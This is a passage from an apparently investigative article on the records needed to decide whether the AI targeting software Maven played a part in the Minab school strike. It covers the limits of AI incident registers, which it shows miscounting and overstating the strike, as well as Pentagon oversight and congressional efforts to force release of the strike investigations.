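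Access logs have the same limit as the Vincennes tapes. They can show how long an officer had a target folder open, but not what the officer read or believed. The Minab inquiry has interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post, so it may hold the best evidence there will ever be on whether anyone skipped a check because they trusted Maven.

The company that supplied a model may know very little about how the military used it. Amodei said he did not know how the military had used Claude in Iran, which suggests that Anthropic had no log of that use, or that he had not seen one. Palantir is in a better position to know, since some of its staff work at Central Command's headquarters.

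Anyone can request military records under the Freedom of Information Act, but agencies may withhold properly classified information. NPR had to sue for the Barisha review and received a redacted copy. Records are harder to get through lawsuits over deaths. The plaintiffs in the UnitedHealth case obtained an order for internal documents, but the main law that lets people sue the US government for wrongful death excludes claims arising from combat. The Minab families have gone to an Iranian court, which cannot make the Pentagon produce a log.

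### How two public registers describe Minab

Because the official records are closed, people who want to know whether AI has killed anyone may turn to public registers of AI incidents. The two best-known registers both cover the Minab strike but describe it differently.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1492* is cautious in its main text. Its title calls Maven a "purportedly" AI-enabled system that was "reportedly" implicated. The description says only that the school may have been mistaken for a military site, possibly because of old data, and that US forces used Maven in the campaign. The entry is based on two press articles, one of them the Guardian essay arguing that AI was unfairly blamed. It does not cite the officials' September account of the inquiry.

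This caution is missing further down the page, where a program has sorted the incident into categories developed at MIT and entered "AI" as the main cause of the risk. The field records which entity "is presented as" the main cause, so it reflects how people have described the incident. A researcher who downloaded the database and counted the incidents marked "AI" could easily miss that.

The OECD monitor's entry, *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran*, goes further. It states that a US military AI system, "reportedly Claude", caused a targeting error that killed 165–180 civilians. The page labels this summary as AI-generated and warns readers not to report it as the OECD's view. No official who has described the inquiry has made so strong a claim, or said that Claude had any part in choosing the school.

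The entry also contradicts itself. It gives the type of harm as death, but classes the event as a hazard, meaning something that could plausibly lead to harm, and explains that "no direct harm or incident has occurred". The program seems to have grouped the articles listed below the summary as one event, then taken the summary from one and the label from another. Most of the articles are Italian pieces from March 18 and 19 about Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon. The explanation for the hazard label is identical to the one attached to an article about Anthropic's lawsuit. The claim about a fatal error matches the monitor's note on an opinion piece about red lines for AI.

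A second entry, OECD's *US Military AI Use Causes Civilian Casualties and Raises Global Security Risks*, attributes more than 160 deaths in Iran to an error in target recognition. Such an error would mean that a vision model had mislabelled the building, which nobody involved in the inquiry has claimed. The entry's explanation is about a contract for software to detect mines in the Strait of Hormuz. A third entry classes the strike as an incident and covers the same deaths, so anyone adding up the monitor's totals would count the children killed in Minab three times.

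### Why an entry is not a finding of cause

Both registers rely on published reports. The OECD's monitor automatically collects and classifies news articles. An event counts as an incident if the use of an AI system led to harm, even indirectly, and otherwise as a hazard or background information. Human editors review submissions to the AI Incident Database, which accepts a new incident only if it has already been reported elsewhere. Neither register has access to military logs. An entry therefore shows that somebody has publicly connected an AI system with a harm, and the evidence for that connection is no stronger than the reports it is based on.

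This is a sensible way to build a register, because if the editors waited for proof of cause, they would leave out nearly every military case, and researchers would have no list of cases to investigate. But it means that a register is a better record of press coverage than of deaths. The Qurmo cousins died in 2019, and a register based on news reports could not have linked their deaths to Maven until Manson's book came out in 2026. Minab, which reporters linked to Claude within weeks, has several entries.

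The evidence can also become circular. If a journalist cites the OECD's statement that AI caused the strike, the monitor can add that article to the same entry. The number of articles attached to an entry is therefore a poor measure of how well the facts are established.

### What official oversight produced in 2026

Official bodies can see records that the people who compile incident registers cannot, but their published work this year has mostly covered procedures. The Government Accountability Office's October survey of ten AI projects did not examine any strike. KJZZ reports that six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations. Some officials were uncertain about monitoring, which also matters for any later inquiry because a system that nobody monitors may leave no record of its mistakes.

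Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that in 2022 the Pentagon assigned oversight of responsible AI use to the small office that the audit focuses on. The office set up a council where parts of the department could compare problems. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that the council stopped meeting in late 2024 and did not resume until August 2025. During the gap, four parts of the department had problems that joint discussion could have eased. The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and deal with the staff shortage, but the auditors wrote that it was "unlikely to fill vacant positions".

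Weapons test reports have also become harder to obtain. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office independently tests major weapons, used to publish an annual report on how well they worked. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the office has removed all its public reports from its website, although the law requires it to publish them. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote to Hegseth in August to ask why. The Pentagon says that cutting the office will save money. Test reports can show how often a weapon misidentifies things, and so how likely it is that misidentification played a part in a given strike, though they cannot establish what happened in that strike.

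A law passed in 2017 also requires the Pentagon to report to Congress each year on operations that killed or injured civilians, with the date, place and estimated number of casualties. The law did not require these reports to include what software the forces had used. Even a complete and honest report could therefore confirm the death of someone like Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi but not help to decide whether Maven had any part in it. The reports would be far more useful for Test 3 if each entry also recorded whether software had proposed the target.

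### The provisions to force release of strike investigations

On March 10 a White House spokesperson said that the Pentagon would release a full report on Minab, as Amnesty International USA notes. In June, President Trump told reporters, "I could have a report for you tomorrow". Both armed services committees have since tried to use the annual defence policy bill to obtain the report.

The House provision, from Representative Sara Jacobs, would give the House committee the final report within 30 days of its completion. House Armed Services Committee Democrats list it among the priorities they won during the committee's work on the bill. The provision is weak because the 30 days don't begin until the inquiry is declared finished. In October the Pentagon still described the nearly finished inquiry as ongoing, according to The Straits Times.

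The Senate committee's provision would withhold 75% of Hegseth's travel budget until the committee receives the investigations into Minab and three strikes in Yemen in 2025, according to Defense News' *Senate eyes Hegseth travel cuts without probes into Iran school bombing* (2026). The Washington Times (2026) adds that the Minab investigation must be unredacted and include all its supporting documents. Requiring those documents is more useful than requiring the final report alone, because the report might give software one sentence and leave the logs and interviews in the annexes. The provision also asks for the unredacted investigation into the January capture of Nicolás Maduro, which could show what Claude did in that raid. Hegseth could still refuse and accept a smaller travel budget.

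Neither provision was law by early December. The House passed its bill 216 to 212 on July 22. In the Senate, a July 14 motion to take up the committee's bill got 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) reports the Senate vote, and a later edition reports the House vote. After Thanksgiving, the leaders of the two committees were still negotiating a joint text, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*. They could drop either provision. If Congress does not pass the bill before the new members arrive in January, both provisions will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

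Both would also send the material to a committee rather than the public. Members could then press for publication, but until they succeeded, outsiders would have to rely on what members chose to say about it.

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January and have promised intense oversight of the Pentagon, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Their committee majorities could subpoena Palantir as well as the Pentagon. But an executive order from November 20 tells federal contractors to consult the administration about any congressional inquiry and to withhold communications that the White House considers privileged. Companies that refuse could lose their contracts, the Los Angeles Times' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House* (2026) reports. Executive privilege exists mainly to keep White House deliberations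 confidential, so it seems a poor fit for a log of what Maven recommended, but a court fight over the question could take years.

### The case for secrecy, and ways to meet it

The Pentagon has good reasons to keep some of these records secret. A target folder can reveal which agent or intercepted phone supplied the information. A model's output can show an enemy what the model recognises and what causes it to make mistakes. An adversary who learned this about Maven could disguise targets from it, as Zaporizhzhia's defenders have tried to do with propane tanks. Witnesses may also speak less freely if they expect their statements to be published.

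These reasons apply more to parts of a record than to the whole. The Army's report on the drone strike that killed six soldiers in Kuwait, in the same war, runs to nearly 400 pages. More than 50 of them are completely blank, and the Army removed many witnesses' names, but the report still shows that an "all clear" sounded about 20 minutes before the drone hit. The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026) notes that some of the soldiers' sworn statements conflict with the Army's conclusion that it had made every effort to protect them. A redacted Minab report that kept the sequence of decisions could also let outsiders compare the official conclusions with the evidence.

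Confidential testimony does not have to prevent the publication of a report. After a serious aircraft accident, the Air Force can hold a safety inquiry that takes privileged statements and a separate inquiry that produces a public report.

For records too sensitive to release even with redactions, Congress could appoint a reviewer with a security clearance who is outside the chain of command. The reviewer would read the originals and publish answers to a few factual questions. Did software propose this target, or had a person already proposed it? How long did the approving officer have the target folder open, and what else was in it? Did anyone drop a check because they expected the software to do it? None of the answers would reveal a source or the resolution of a satellite. The Government Accountability Office already has auditors with clearances and answers to Congress, so it could do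 the work if it had technical help.

The public would have to trust the reviewer, who would in turn rely on the Pentagon to hand over everything. Letting the reviewer search the systems directly, instead of waiting for selected files, would reduce that reliance. So would requiring commands to preserve the software version, its output and the access logs after any strike that may have killed civilians. The Pentagon would not have to publish any of these records. This requirement would have been most useful on February 28, before anyone updated Maven.
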